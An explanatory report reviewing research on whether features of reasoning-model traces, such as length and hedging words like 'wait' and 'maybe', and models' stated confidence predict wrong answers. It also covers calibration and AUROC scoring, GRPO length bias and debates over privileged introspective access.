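# Surface cues in reasoning traces, wrong answers and a model's stated confidence

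## What is being tested: trace cues, stated confidence and where confidence comes from

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length, in what is called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Some traces go straight to a result. Others hedge, backtrack, switch answers and recheck steps, and researchers have linked several of these visible features to wrong answers. If asked, the model will also give a number for how likely its answer is to be right. A user therefore has two possible warning signs, the features of the trace and the stated confidence. The stated confidence might only summarize what the trace already shows, or it might carry information about the model's uncertainty that a reader couldn't get from the text.

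An invented example helps with the vocabulary. The question is how many two-digit numbers are divisible by 6 or by 8, and the model writes:

> Multiples of 6 with two digits: 12 up to 96, so 15 of them. Multiples of 8: 16 up to 96, so 11. That gives 26. Wait, 24 is on both lists. Maybe write them all out: 12, 16, 18, 24, 30... no, too long, back to the two counts. On both lists: 24, 48, 72. That's 3, so 26 − 3 = 23. Hmm, check the sixes again: 96 / 6 = 16, drop the 6 itself, 15. Good. The answer is 23. I am 85% confident.

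The right answer is 22. The trace leaves out 96, which is also on both lists, and the check near the end goes over a count that was already correct.

The 85% is the model's stated confidence, which papers usually call verbalized confidence. It can be a phrase instead of a number. For example, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) used a scale of ten phrases from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0).

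A surface cue is any feature of the trace that someone could count from the text alone, without judging whether the reasoning is valid. The simplest is length. "Wait", "Maybe" and "Hmm" are hesitation markers, words that signal doubt or reconsideration. Backtracking is abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point, as when the model starts to write out the whole list and then stops. The numbers 26 and 23 are answer proposals, or candidate final answers, and replacing 26 with 23 is answer switching. The recount of the sixes is self-verification, whether or not it changes anything. The missing 96 is not a surface cue, because a reader has to do the arithmetic to spot it. A reader who does the arithmetic will know the answer is wrong, however calm the prose is.

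### Scoring a confidence number

A model's stated confidence can be good in two ways, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls calibration and sensitivity. A model can have one without the other.

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 85% confidence, about 85% should be correct. To calculate the calibration error, a researcher groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

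Sensitivity measures whether stated confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Three imaginary models each answer ten questions, getting seven right and three wrong. Each model has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

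| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 |
| Middling | 90% on five answers (4 right, 1 wrong), 50% on the other five (3 right, 2 wrong) | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Boastful | 99% on the seven right answers, 90% on the three wrong ones | 0.28 | 1.00 |

For the middling model, the right answer has the higher stated confidence in 8 of the 21 pairs, ties in 10 and loses in 3, so AUROC is (8 + 5) / 21, or 0.62. The flat model gives its average success rate every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but all 21 pairs are ties and its confidence is useless as a warning. The boastful model is badly overconfident, but a reader who learned to treat its 90% as a sign of a wrong answer would never be misled.

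Real models can come close to stating the same confidence for every answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong. If such a model scored 95% on an easy test, its calibration error would make it appear well calibrated.

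AUROC can also mislead. Suppose a test has 50 easy questions, of which a model gets 45 right, and 50 hard ones, of which it gets 15 right. The model states 90% confidence on every easy question and 30% on every hard one. Calibration error is again zero, and AUROC over the whole test is 0.81. But within each group AUROC is exactly 0.5, which is chance level. The model's confidence separates easy questions from hard ones, but doesn't help identify which answers within each group are wrong.

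### Where the 85% might come from

On the self-observation account, a model bases its stated confidence on what its trace shows, as an outside reader could. In the narrow form of this account, the model relies on countable cues, in a way a script could imitate, so three hesitation markers and a change of answer would lower its confidence. In the broad form, it relies on the alternatives and arguments in the text, which requires following the reasoning. For example, its confidence in the answer 23 would stay fairly high if the trace rejected 26 for a good reason, no other answer competed with 23, and one check found no error.

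The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed something similar for people around 1970. His self-perception theory holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing their behaviour, much as an onlooker would. Greenwald (1975), comparing the theory with its rival, cognitive dissonance, quotes its condition that people do this only to the extent that their internal cues are weak or ambiguous. If language models work in a comparable way, a model could use both self-observation and direct access, relying on its trace only where its internal signal is poor.

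The direct-access account is the view that stated confidence reports an internal estimate of uncertainty which an outside reader of the trace cannot recover. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, described a similarly named "direct-access hypothesis", on which people predict what they will remember by reading off the strength of the memory itself. Koriat favoured a cue-utilization view, on which people infer how well they will do from cues that usually go with success. Some cues belong to the item (how closely two words in a pair are related), some to the conditions of study (how often the pair came up), and some are internal signs such as how easily an answer comes to mind. If so, the judgments are only as good as the cues. In four experiments with word pairs, people gave too little weight to the conditions of study. Practice made them better at telling which items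 they would recall, but it also made them underconfident, which worsened their calibration.

Koriat's distinction doesn't fit language models neatly. A judgment can be inferential in Koriat's sense and still rest on a cue that an onlooker lacks, such as a feeling of ease. For language models, the relevant distinction is between what a reader could work out from the text and what they could not. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) draws a related contrast between a latent variable that the model reads out and confidence that emerges only after the model has sampled alternatives.

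The human research also gives reason for caution about effort as a cue. *Knowing by Doing* (Koriat, 2015) reviews studies in which people who took longer over an answer were less confident in it. Part of this link seems causal, because confidence also rose when experimenters used priming to speed up responses. Here people judge their confidence after doing the work and base that judgment on it. Koriat, Maayan and Nussinson (2006) connect this to an old question about whether subjective experience drives behaviour or follows from it.

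Another possible explanation is the common-cause account, in which one internal state produces both the hesitant trace and the low stated confidence, and neither causes the other. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) reports a pattern consistent with this account. After fine-tuning on confidence, models wrote much longer outputs and checked themselves more often on questions where their stated confidence was low. The paper's interpretation is that the model compensates for low confidence by reasoning further. That may be so, but the same correlation would appear if the long, hesitant trace were lowering the stated confidence.

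The least interesting possibility is that confidence depends only on the type of question and not on the trace. The model would then state about 85% confidence on counting problems whether or not the trace is clean. The 0.81 in the easy-and-hard example came from a model like this.

### What "direct access" can mean in a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has no private store of facts about its uncertainty separate from the text, although the term "internal estimate" suggests one.

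A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and uses it to pick the next token. The hidden state depends only on the token at that position and the tokens before it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact. van Duijn and colleagues describe the model as a function without memory, f(p) → a, where p is the prompt and a is the answer. Anything the model uses from an earlier exchange must be in the prompt again.

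Write θ for the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, and s for all the text so far, including the question and the trace. The internal state is then

h = F(θ, s)

and the stated confidence depends on h. Run the same weights over the same text and the same state comes out, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. Chance does enter when the model samples a token, but once it has sampled one, that token is part of s. The weights are the same for every question. So anything that makes this confidence differ from the confidence on some other question has come in through the text.

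Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, for almost any setting of the weights, two different texts produce different hidden states at the last token. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models, and they give an algorithm that reconstructs the input text from the hidden states. So when a model states its confidence, its hidden state still reflects any "wait" earlier in the trace. The theorem doesn't establish whether the stated confidence depends on that information.

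"Direct access" must therefore mean a computation that this model performs on the text and an outside reader does not, rather than access to hidden facts independent of the text.

In the example, the trace lists "24, 48, 72" and stops. Suppose the model put 60% probability on the full stop after 72 and 40% on a comma, which would have led on to 96. The text shows only the full stop, but later positions in a transformer can draw on states computed at earlier ones, so the close call could help lower the model's stated confidence to 85%. Another model reading the trace could recover the 40% only by running the first model's weights over the text. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2026 finding of roughly this kind, in which a model computes confidence while it answers, stores it at positions next to the answer and retrieves it when prompted for it.

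### Privileged access

Researchers who study introspection in language models call this asymmetry privileged access, a term borrowed from philosophy of mind. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, explain it with hunger. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to go by your face or what you tell them. For language models, they propose a strict version in which an observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity, but the model can because its internal states encode it.

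An observer with the weights and enough computing power could recover the model's entire state, since the text and weights determine it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines introspection as a process that yields information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's example of what this excludes, somebody takes a sleeper's temperature, and the sleeper wakes, looks at the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

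They also ran a test that is quite close to the confidence question. They had four models write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, was high or low. The models went by the style of the text. Whatever the real setting, they nearly always answered high when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when it asked for a factual one. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than one another's.

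*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets a condition called internality, which is harder to meet when a model has written a reasoning trace. The internal state must influence the report by a route that does not pass through the model's own earlier output. If someone could infer the report from that output, the report does not demonstrate introspective awareness. A confidence stated after two thousand words of visible doubt can hardly meet this condition. It may still come from an internal estimate, but we can't tell from the number alone.

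Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require that a report depend on features of the hidden states that cannot be recovered from the input alone. Read literally, this requirement could not be met by an untouched transformer, because the input fixes the hidden states. Their experiments use a weaker test, which checks whether a simple classifier that sees only the input embeddings, the model's first numerical encoding of the words, can do as well as the model. In the studies they re-examined, it could. Adding something directly to the activations changes the hidden states without changing the text, and Singh and colleagues accept that experiments designed this way meet the access condition.

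They also hold that privileged access is not enough for introspection. A model that classifies the sentiment of a review reads its own hidden states, and nobody calls that introspection. For introspection in the strong sense, they want evidence of a second-order computation, in which the model represents its own states as states. Direct access to uncertainty is a weaker claim. It could be true of a model that has a useful internal signal feeding into the number it gives but has nothing resembling self-awareness.

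Researchers still dispute whether language models have even the weaker form of self-knowledge. Van Duijn and colleagues call the evidence mixed. In one result they cite, a fine-tuned model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. But in another, models' judgments about grammar tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

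### What each account predicts

Four kinds of study are relevant to the choice. Researchers can use regression to estimate how much of the variation in stated confidence is explained by cue counts. They can give the trace to a reader model, a separate model that estimates the first model's confidence or correctness. They can edit the trace and ask the first model for its confidence again. Or they can measure and alter the first model's internal states.

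| Account | Regression on cue counts | Reader model | Edited trace | Internal measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-observation, narrow | Counts explain most of the confidence, even among traces for the same question | Matches the model, and so does a formula based on counts | Adding or deleting "wait" moves the number although the argument stays the same | The confidence signal shifts as the cues appear |
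| Self-observation, broad | Counts explain part of it, as rough stand-ins for open alternatives | A competent reader matches the model, a formula does not | Filler words do little; a new rival answer or objection moves the number | The signal shifts where alternatives come up or drop out |
| Direct access | Counts leave much unexplained, and the remainder still separates right from wrong | Falls short of the model | Cosmetic edits do little, and the number still tracks errors once the visible doubts are gone | A signal predicts the number beyond what a reader can; altering it moves the number with the text unchanged |
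| Common cause | Counts may explain a lot | May do well, since the trace shows the symptoms | Editing the hesitation does little | One state, present before the hesitation, predicts both, and altering it moves both |
| Question type | Counts matter across questions and stop mattering among traces for one question | A reader with only the question does as well | Little happens unless the question changes | The signal is in place by the end of the question and stays put |

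A regression alone is weak evidence, because narrow self-observation and a common cause can both produce a strong correlation. Editing the trace should help separate the two, but not cleanly, because deleting a "wait" also changes every hidden state from that point on. Even on the direct-access account, an edit can change the stated confidence if it changes what the model computes about its answer. The informative comparison is between edits that change only the wording and edits that change the reasoning.

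A reader model's success or failure can have more than one explanation. A weak reader may miss cues that are plainly in the text. A strong one may solve the problem itself, notice the missing 96 and predict the error without using any sign of doubt. And if a company shows outsiders only a summary of the trace, the reader has less text than the model had, so its failure doesn't show whether the model has privileged access.

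Human studies show versions of both problems. Koriat's 1997 paper notes that one person's predictions of what they will remember also predict moderately well what someone else will remember, possibly because the same items are hard for everyone. This is the question-type account again, and shared difficulty can make an outsider look well informed. The later review describes people watching a learner who seemed to spend more time on some word pairs than on others. The watchers could see this cue, but they did not take the extra time as a sign of difficulty until they had studied such pairs themselves.

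The text around a trace can also affect the model's stated confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed the same partial reasoning traces in different contexts and asked the model for its confidence. On average, confidence was lower in the plain baseline context than in the others. This is hard to explain with a strict form of self-observation, in which the trace is the only input.

A cue such as time spent on a problem can go with either higher or lower confidence. In one experiment that Koriat describes, participants could earn either one point or five for solving a problem. They spent longer on the five-point problems and were more confident in those solutions. Among problems worth the same number of points, the longer they took, the less confident they were. If something similar happens in reasoning models, with some traces long because the model is struggling and others long because the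 prompt asked for care, a regression that pools them could find a coefficient near zero on length even though length affected every stated confidence.

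## Observational studies of trace length and wrong answers

In 2025 several groups noticed that reasoning models, particularly DeepSeek's R1, write longer traces on average when they get the answer wrong. This average difference might not help identify wrong answers, because a few very long traces could produce it even if most right and wrong traces were similar in length. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) therefore compared how well trace length and the model's stated confidence rank individual answers by how likely they are to be correct.

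Devic and colleagues tested six reasoning models built from the Qwen2.5 family, four with 32 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. Most of these models learned to reason by imitating traces R1 had written. One of them, Skywork-OR1, also went through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for right answers. The comparison models were the ordinary Qwen2.5 models, which had no reasoning training.

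The ten datasets covered medical exams, trivia, general knowledge and science, with 1,000 questions from each. One prompt asked for confidence as a phrase, another as a number from 0 to 100, and a third as a number for each of the model's five best guesses. The length score treated a shorter trace as higher confidence. With the 0-to-100 prompt, the average AUROCs over the ten datasets were as follows.

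| Model (32B) | Length | Stated confidence | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.598 | 0.684 | 0.674 |
| iw-SFT | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.766 |
| OpenThinker2 | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.768 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| R1-Distill | 0.685 | 0.724 | 0.746 |

Averaged over all three prompts, trace length scores within 2 to 3 points (0.02 to 0.03) of stated confidence for every reasoning model, but about 8 points below it for the ordinary 32B Qwen.

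Devic and colleagues put trace length and stated confidence on the same scale and added them. For the 32B reasoning models, the sum did better than either score alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. That would be very unlikely if stated confidence carried no information beyond length.

All three prompts told the model to assess its confidence before it finished thinking, and going back and forth over that assessment would have lengthened the trace. This could make the result circular, but when Devic and colleagues asked three of the 32B models only for an answer, the average AUROC of length changed by no more than 0.005.

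Scores vary widely around the averages. In a separate run with the answer-only prompt, length scored 0.810 for OpenThinker2 on TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions, and 0.787 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. It scored only 0.616 on SuperGPQA, which has hard multiple-choice questions from many graduate disciplines, and 0.643 on Folktexts, where the model has to guess from census details whether somebody's income is above a threshold. Two people with the same details can have different incomes, so some of the errors on Folktexts are unavoidable however the model reasons. The lowest score was 0.489, slightly worse than chance, for Nemotron, a 7B model, on SuperGPQA with the phrase prompt.

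### Is reasoning training necessary?

Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes a useful signal only after reasoning training, but their tables don't entirely support this. When the prompt asked for five guesses, length scored 0.759 on TriviaQA and 0.693 on MMLU for the ordinary 32B Qwen.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), a single-author preprint, disputes the conclusion. The study collected eight answers to every question from each of eight open-weight models. Four of the eight were two Qwen3 models, each run with its reasoning mode on and off, so the weights were identical in both conditions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, length had a mean AUROC of 0.872 for the reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. The highest score, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training. Althoubi had predicted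 the opposite in writing before running the analysis.

Althoubi attributes this to the format of the answer. Length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended maths, but between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple choice, where response lengths vary less.

Format can't be the full explanation, because two of the ten datasets that Devic and colleagues used ask for free-form answers. On one of them, NonambigQA, length scored close to chance for the ordinary 32B Qwen with two of the three prompts, but at least 0.73 for OpenThinker2 with all three. The difference may depend on whether the model writes enough for length to vary. An ordinary model answers a trivia question in a few sentences, whether or not it is right. On TriviaQA, Qwen's right answers averaged 755 characters and its wrong ones 886, compared with 2,666 and 4,601 for Skywork-OR1. A competition problem makes even an ordinary model write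 out its working, and reasoning training may make length vary in a similar way on questions that don't require working.

MATH-500 contains both easy and hard problems, and Althoubi notes that trace length rises with difficulty on it. A high maths score, such as the AUROC of 0.87, could therefore come largely from separating hard problems from easy ones, as in the earlier example where confidence scored 0.81 overall but 0.5 within each group.

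### Question difficulty

To check whether problem difficulty explained the link between trace length and errors, Devic and colleagues tested OpenThinker2 on 10,000 problems from DeepMath, a maths dataset in which another language model rated each problem's difficulty. Among right answers, traces were longer for harder problems, so difficulty does affect length. But within each difficulty level, length still predicted errors better than chance, and so did stated confidence.

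This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the ratings are coarse, and problems with the same rating can be easy or hard for this model. Length could predict wrong answers well by separating the easy problems from the hard ones, without helping to tell which attempts at a given problem are wrong. Devic and colleagues acknowledge that another measure of difficulty, such as expert ratings or the time a person needs, might track length more closely.

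A better control is to have the model answer the same question many times and compare the attempts, which differ only in the tokens the model sampled. Everything about the question stays fixed, including the topic, the number of steps it needs and whatever makes it hard for this particular model, which an outside rater may not know.

In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) compared the accuracy of the shortest trace, the longest and a random one from 20 attempts at each question. The questions came from three maths competitions with 30 problems each, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. These are the average percentages correct on the maths problems.

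| Model | Shortest trace | Random trace | Longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| R1-670B | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

R1-32B is the model that Devic and colleagues call R1-Distill. An unusually long trace is stronger evidence of a wrong answer than an unusually short one is of a right answer. The longest trace was 12 to 19 percentage points less accurate than a random one, while for three of the four models the shortest was only 2 to 5 points more accurate. In some individual competitions, the shortest trace was less accurate than a random one. For example, QwQ-32B scored 66.7% on AIME 2025 with its shortest traces and 72.3% with random ones, though with 30 problems that gap is fewer than two questions.

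Hassid and colleagues also sorted the questions into thirds by how often each model got them right. Harder questions had longer traces, up to 2.9 times as long. But among the hardest maths questions, R1-670B averaged 23,000 tokens when it was right and 31,700 when it was wrong. The two patterns are compatible because a hard question takes more work, and an attempt that runs longer than usual for that question is more likely to have failed.

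The study did not collect the models' stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether they use any of this. It does show that the trace contains information about the particular attempt and not just about the question. If a model based its confidence only on the type of question, it would give all 20 attempts about the same confidence and miss that information.

### The length bias in GRPO

Long wrong answers might also be a side effect of how developers train reasoning models. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes a group of responses to each problem. The algorithm then calculates an advantage A for each response, which is positive if the response did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse. Training makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely.

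In the original version, the algorithm divides the advantage by the length of the response. Each token in a response o, which has |o| tokens, gets a push proportional to

A / |o|

If two wrong responses both have A = −1, each token gets a push of −0.002 in a 500-token response but only −0.0002 in a 5,000-token one, so the algorithm discourages the longer mistake's tokens a tenth as strongly. Dividing by length favours short responses when the answer is right, because each token gets a larger positive push. Over many rounds of training, a model could learn to write short responses when it is right and long ones when it is wrong, even if length had nothing to do with uncertainty.

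A corrected version, Dr. GRPO, drops the division. Devic and colleagues trained the ordinary 7B Qwen on maths problems separately with each version, for about 200 steps, and tested it on their ten datasets. The average AUROC of length was 0.558 before training, 0.585 after GRPO and 0.591 after Dr. GRPO, so length became slightly more useful even without the bias.

However, those gains show only that a small model can improve by three points without the bias. The 32B reasoning models were 2 to 18 points ahead of the ordinary 32B Qwen, depending on the model and the prompt, and all but one of the leads were at least 7 points. Most of these models learned from R1's traces, and DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO. Skywork-OR1 had its own reinforcement learning without the length division, but it started from R1-Distill, so Devic and colleagues concede that it could have inherited the pattern.

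The bias does seem to affect the very longest traces. On TriviaQA, the GRPO model's wrong answers averaged 2,846 characters and its right ones 795, but the medians were 836 and 631. With Dr. GRPO the averages were much closer, at 1,314 and 1,003. Yet length had a higher AUROC with Dr. GRPO (0.683) than with GRPO (0.643). A few extremely long wrong answers can raise the average a lot but barely change the AUROC, which depends only on how answers rank by length.

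### Forking tokens

The explanation that Devic and colleagues favour involves what they call forking tokens, which are tokens that tend to appear where the model could easily have written something else. The measure is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th candidate. Entropy is zero if one candidate has all the probability. For a 60/40 split, like the one between the full stop and the comma in the earlier counting example, it is 0.67 with natural logarithms. A forking token is one for which this entropy is high on average over all the places where it appears. For Skywork-OR1 the list includes "Could", "Probably", "Another", "wait" and "maybe".

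For each dataset, Devic and colleagues took the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy and counted them in every trace. Across the ten datasets, the median rank correlation between this count and trace length was above 0.8 for both of the reasoning models they examined. The count was also about as good as length at predicting errors. For OpenThinker2 it had an average AUROC of 0.738, against 0.728 for length in the same run. Counting a single word did nearly as well, at 0.724, and on seven of the ten datasets the best word was "maybe". (They picked the best word after seeing the results on each dataset, which flatters it a little.)

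On this account, a model that is unsure reaches more points where it could go several ways, and exploring them makes the trace longer. Length then predicts wrong answers because it roughly tracks the number of such points. That is plausible, but length could also explain the word counts, since almost any common word turns up more often in a longer text. Althoubi found that a count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" had an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, which fell to 0.474 after a statistical correction for length. In that case, the words seem to have been useful only as a measure of length.

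The same run included a score that an outside reader could not calculate from the text, the total log-probability that the model gave to its own tokens. Its average AUROC for OpenThinker2 was 0.744, hardly better than counting tokens. Every extra token lowers the total, so the score is partly a measure of length, and a model might have a better internal signal. For these reasons, the result is not evidence against direct access. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, warn that many methods for estimating uncertainty rely implicitly on length, and they report results with and without a control for it.

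### Where length fails

Trace length predicts wrong answers least well on benchmarks that the model finds very hard. Across the ten datasets, the AUROC of length rose with the model's accuracy, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74 for the three reasoning models that Devic and colleagues plotted. They mention an earlier study that found length a weaker signal than they did, partly on a benchmark where models got fewer than 10% of the questions right. Comparisons of traces for the same question also fail to link longer traces to wrong answers when the questions are hard. On the hardest third of GPQA-Diamond, three of the four models that Hassid and colleagues tested wrote slightly longer traces when they were right, and the fourth showed no difference.

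Part of the reason is luck. If a model has no idea and picks one of four options, it will be right a quarter of the time, and nothing in the trace can distinguish the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Althoubi works out what this costs. Let a be the model's accuracy and c the chance of a lucky guess. If the model either knows the answer or guesses at random, the share of questions it knows is

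K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

and the best AUROC that any signal from its own output could reach is

K/a + ½ (1 − K) c/a

The first term is the share of right answers that weren't guesses, which a perfect signal would rank above every wrong answer. The second is the share that were lucky guesses, which on average can only tie with wrong answers. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% on GPQA-Diamond with four options, so it answered about 18% of the questions correctly without guessing, and more than half of its right answers were guesses. The AUROC ceiling is therefore 0.735. This is an idealization, because real models can often rule out an option or two, but an AUROC of 0.6 on a hard multiple-choice test isn't as bad as it looks.

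Factors other than low accuracy also affect how well trace length scores. OpenThinker2 was 54% accurate on NonambigQA and 72% accurate on Folktexts, yet with the 0-to-100 prompt, trace length scored 0.732 on NonambigQA and only 0.641 on Folktexts.

On very easy questions there may be no errors to predict. In the easiest third of GPQA-Diamond, all four models in the Hassid study were right on every attempt. When models did make mistakes on easy questions, the difference in length was large. On the easiest third of the maths problems, R1-32B averaged 4,900 tokens for right answers and 13,700 for wrong ones.

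Truncation can make trace length appear to predict errors better than it does. Developers and researchers usually set a maximum number of tokens, and a trace that hits the limit may never reach an answer. If the grader marks such traces wrong, the longest traces are wrong automatically. The main tables in Devic and colleagues come from runs with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which is low for reasoning models. The run behind the TriviaQA and SuperGPQA scores of 0.810 and 0.616 had a limit of 8,192. Compared with the 4,096-token run using the same answer-only prompt, the average in that run fell from 0.735 to 0.728 for OpenThinker2 and from 0.720 to 0.693 for Skywork-OR1. Most of the signal remained, and less truncation may account for some of the drop, though the 8,192-token run also used a higher temperature.

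Hassid and colleagues excluded unfinished traces because many of them were stuck in endless loops. Their result therefore can't be an artefact of the limit, but it also doesn't cover the worst long traces a user might meet.

Even where trace length helps identify wrong answers, a cut-off that suits one kind of question may not suit another. For all eight models Althoubi tested, length had a lower AUROC on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500, by between 0.079 and 0.220. AUROC generally fell more for length than for the other signals in the study.

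### Models trained to write less

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a correct answer of 50 tokens the same reward as one of 2,000, as *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out, and this has encouraged models to write thousands of tokens. Many developers now add a penalty for length. This could change what a long trace means. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a common form of the reward for a response of l tokens:

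R = 1 − γl if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

where γ is a small number. A wrong answer earns nothing whatever its length, so only right answers come under direct pressure to be short. This could widen the gap between right and wrong answers. But a model can't be certain in advance which attempts will succeed, so it may learn to be brief in all of them.

So far, the link between longer traces and wrong answers seems to survive training for shorter reasoning. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) trained models to stop reasoning sooner and tested them on MATH-500 and two maths competitions. Wrong answers tended to have longer traces on all three, and the training shifted the lengths of right and wrong answers alike. That suggests the difference in average length persists, although AUROC also depends on how much the two groups overlap.

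*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that favoured short responses whether or not they were right. The model at first wrote less without losing accuracy. Later in training its traces grew again, mainly because its wrong answers were getting longer. If anything, the length penalty eventually made a long trace a stronger sign of error.

Other kinds of length training might damage the cue. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes three. ThinkPrune cuts off responses at a fixed limit during training. L1 gives the model a target length and penalizes responses that are too long or too short. If a model learned to hit the target perfectly, its traces would all be the same length, and length couldn't predict anything. The third method penalizes a response for being longer than the model's other attempts at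 the same problem, which is the variation Hassid and colleagues found informative.

Training a model to write less can also cause errors. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared models trained with length penalties of different strengths and found that accuracy did not simply rise or fall with average length. As outputs got longer, the model's most common answer to a question was more often right, but its individual answers varied more. Because the study compares different models, it doesn't show whether the longer traces of any one model are more likely to be wrong. The results suggest that a heavily penalized model might make some mistakes because it stops too soon, and a user watching for long traces would miss those.

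Some models also have a setting for reasoning effort, which could make trace length depend on the user's choice rather than on the problem. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that the setting had little effect on length in the two models it tested. On arithmetic, the average number of tokens was almost the same at high and low effort, and on tasks with longer traces the change was small compared with the differences between tasks. The paper interprets this to mean that the setting mostly caps how much the model writes, while training determines how much it writes on each problem. If so, changing the setting should not much affect trace length as a cue to wrong answers, at least until traces start to reach the cap.

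## Observational studies of hesitation and hedging words

A count of hesitation markers can predict wrong answers just because it rises with trace length, as seems to have happened in Althoubi's data. Using "wait" or "maybe" as a warning sign therefore requires evidence that the words predict errors better than length alone. It would also help to know whether the words indicate a failed attempt or only a hard question.

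### Building a word-based predictor

The first step is to choose a lexicon, the list of words to look for. A researcher can take one from linguistics, ask language models to suggest words, or find words that appear more often in traces that end in wrong answers. The last method needs graded answers, and the words it finds may reflect the topic more than doubt.

A script then searches each trace for the words. It should match only whole words, so that it doesn't find "may" inside "maybe" or "wait" inside "await". It will still count words used in another sense, such as "wait" in "The average wait is 12 minutes" or "likely" when a dice problem says "equally likely".

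The predictor can use the matches as a yes-or-no feature, a count or a rate. Suppose one trace has 6 hedges in 1,000 words and another has 15 in 5,000. The longer trace has the higher count, but the shorter one has twice the rate (6 per thousand words against 3). If long traces are more often wrong, the count will predict errors partly because it rises with length, which the rate adjusts for.

Finally, the researcher fits the predictor on some answers and tests it on others. New questions from the same benchmark share its topics and format, so they are an easier test than a different benchmark or model.

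Even a perfect match can be ambiguous. A script counts one hesitation marker in "Wait, the train leaves at 9:40" whether or not the model is in doubt. If the model has just done a calculation with 9:10, "wait" marks real doubt about that work. If it has finished and is rechecking the figures in the question, the sentence is a routine check that found nothing wrong. And if its training data was full of paragraphs that open with "Wait", the word may just be habit, and the reasoning continues as before.

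### Words that go with wrong answers

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, studied DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which both showed their full traces. Both models got around 70% right on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 maths problems, and about 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many fields.

For every common word, the researchers divided the accuracy of answers whose traces contained it by the model's average accuracy on that benchmark. "Complexity" had the lowest ratio, averaging 0.59 across the four combinations of model and benchmark, so answers with "complexity" in the trace were right 59% as often as usual. "Guess" (0.67), "stuck" (0.70) and "hard" (0.72) had the next lowest ratios. "Likely", "probably" and "possibly" were also among the 25 words with the lowest ratios.

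Vanhoyweghen and colleagues point out that people use the same words to express uncertainty. But the researchers' 25 words also include "four", "per", "positions" and "constraints", which look more like words from counting problems. Discrete maths was the weakest area of Omni-MATH for both models (R1 got 58% there and 78% in algebra). A model answering a question about seating four people in different positions could use these words in its trace and get the answer wrong without expressing any doubt.

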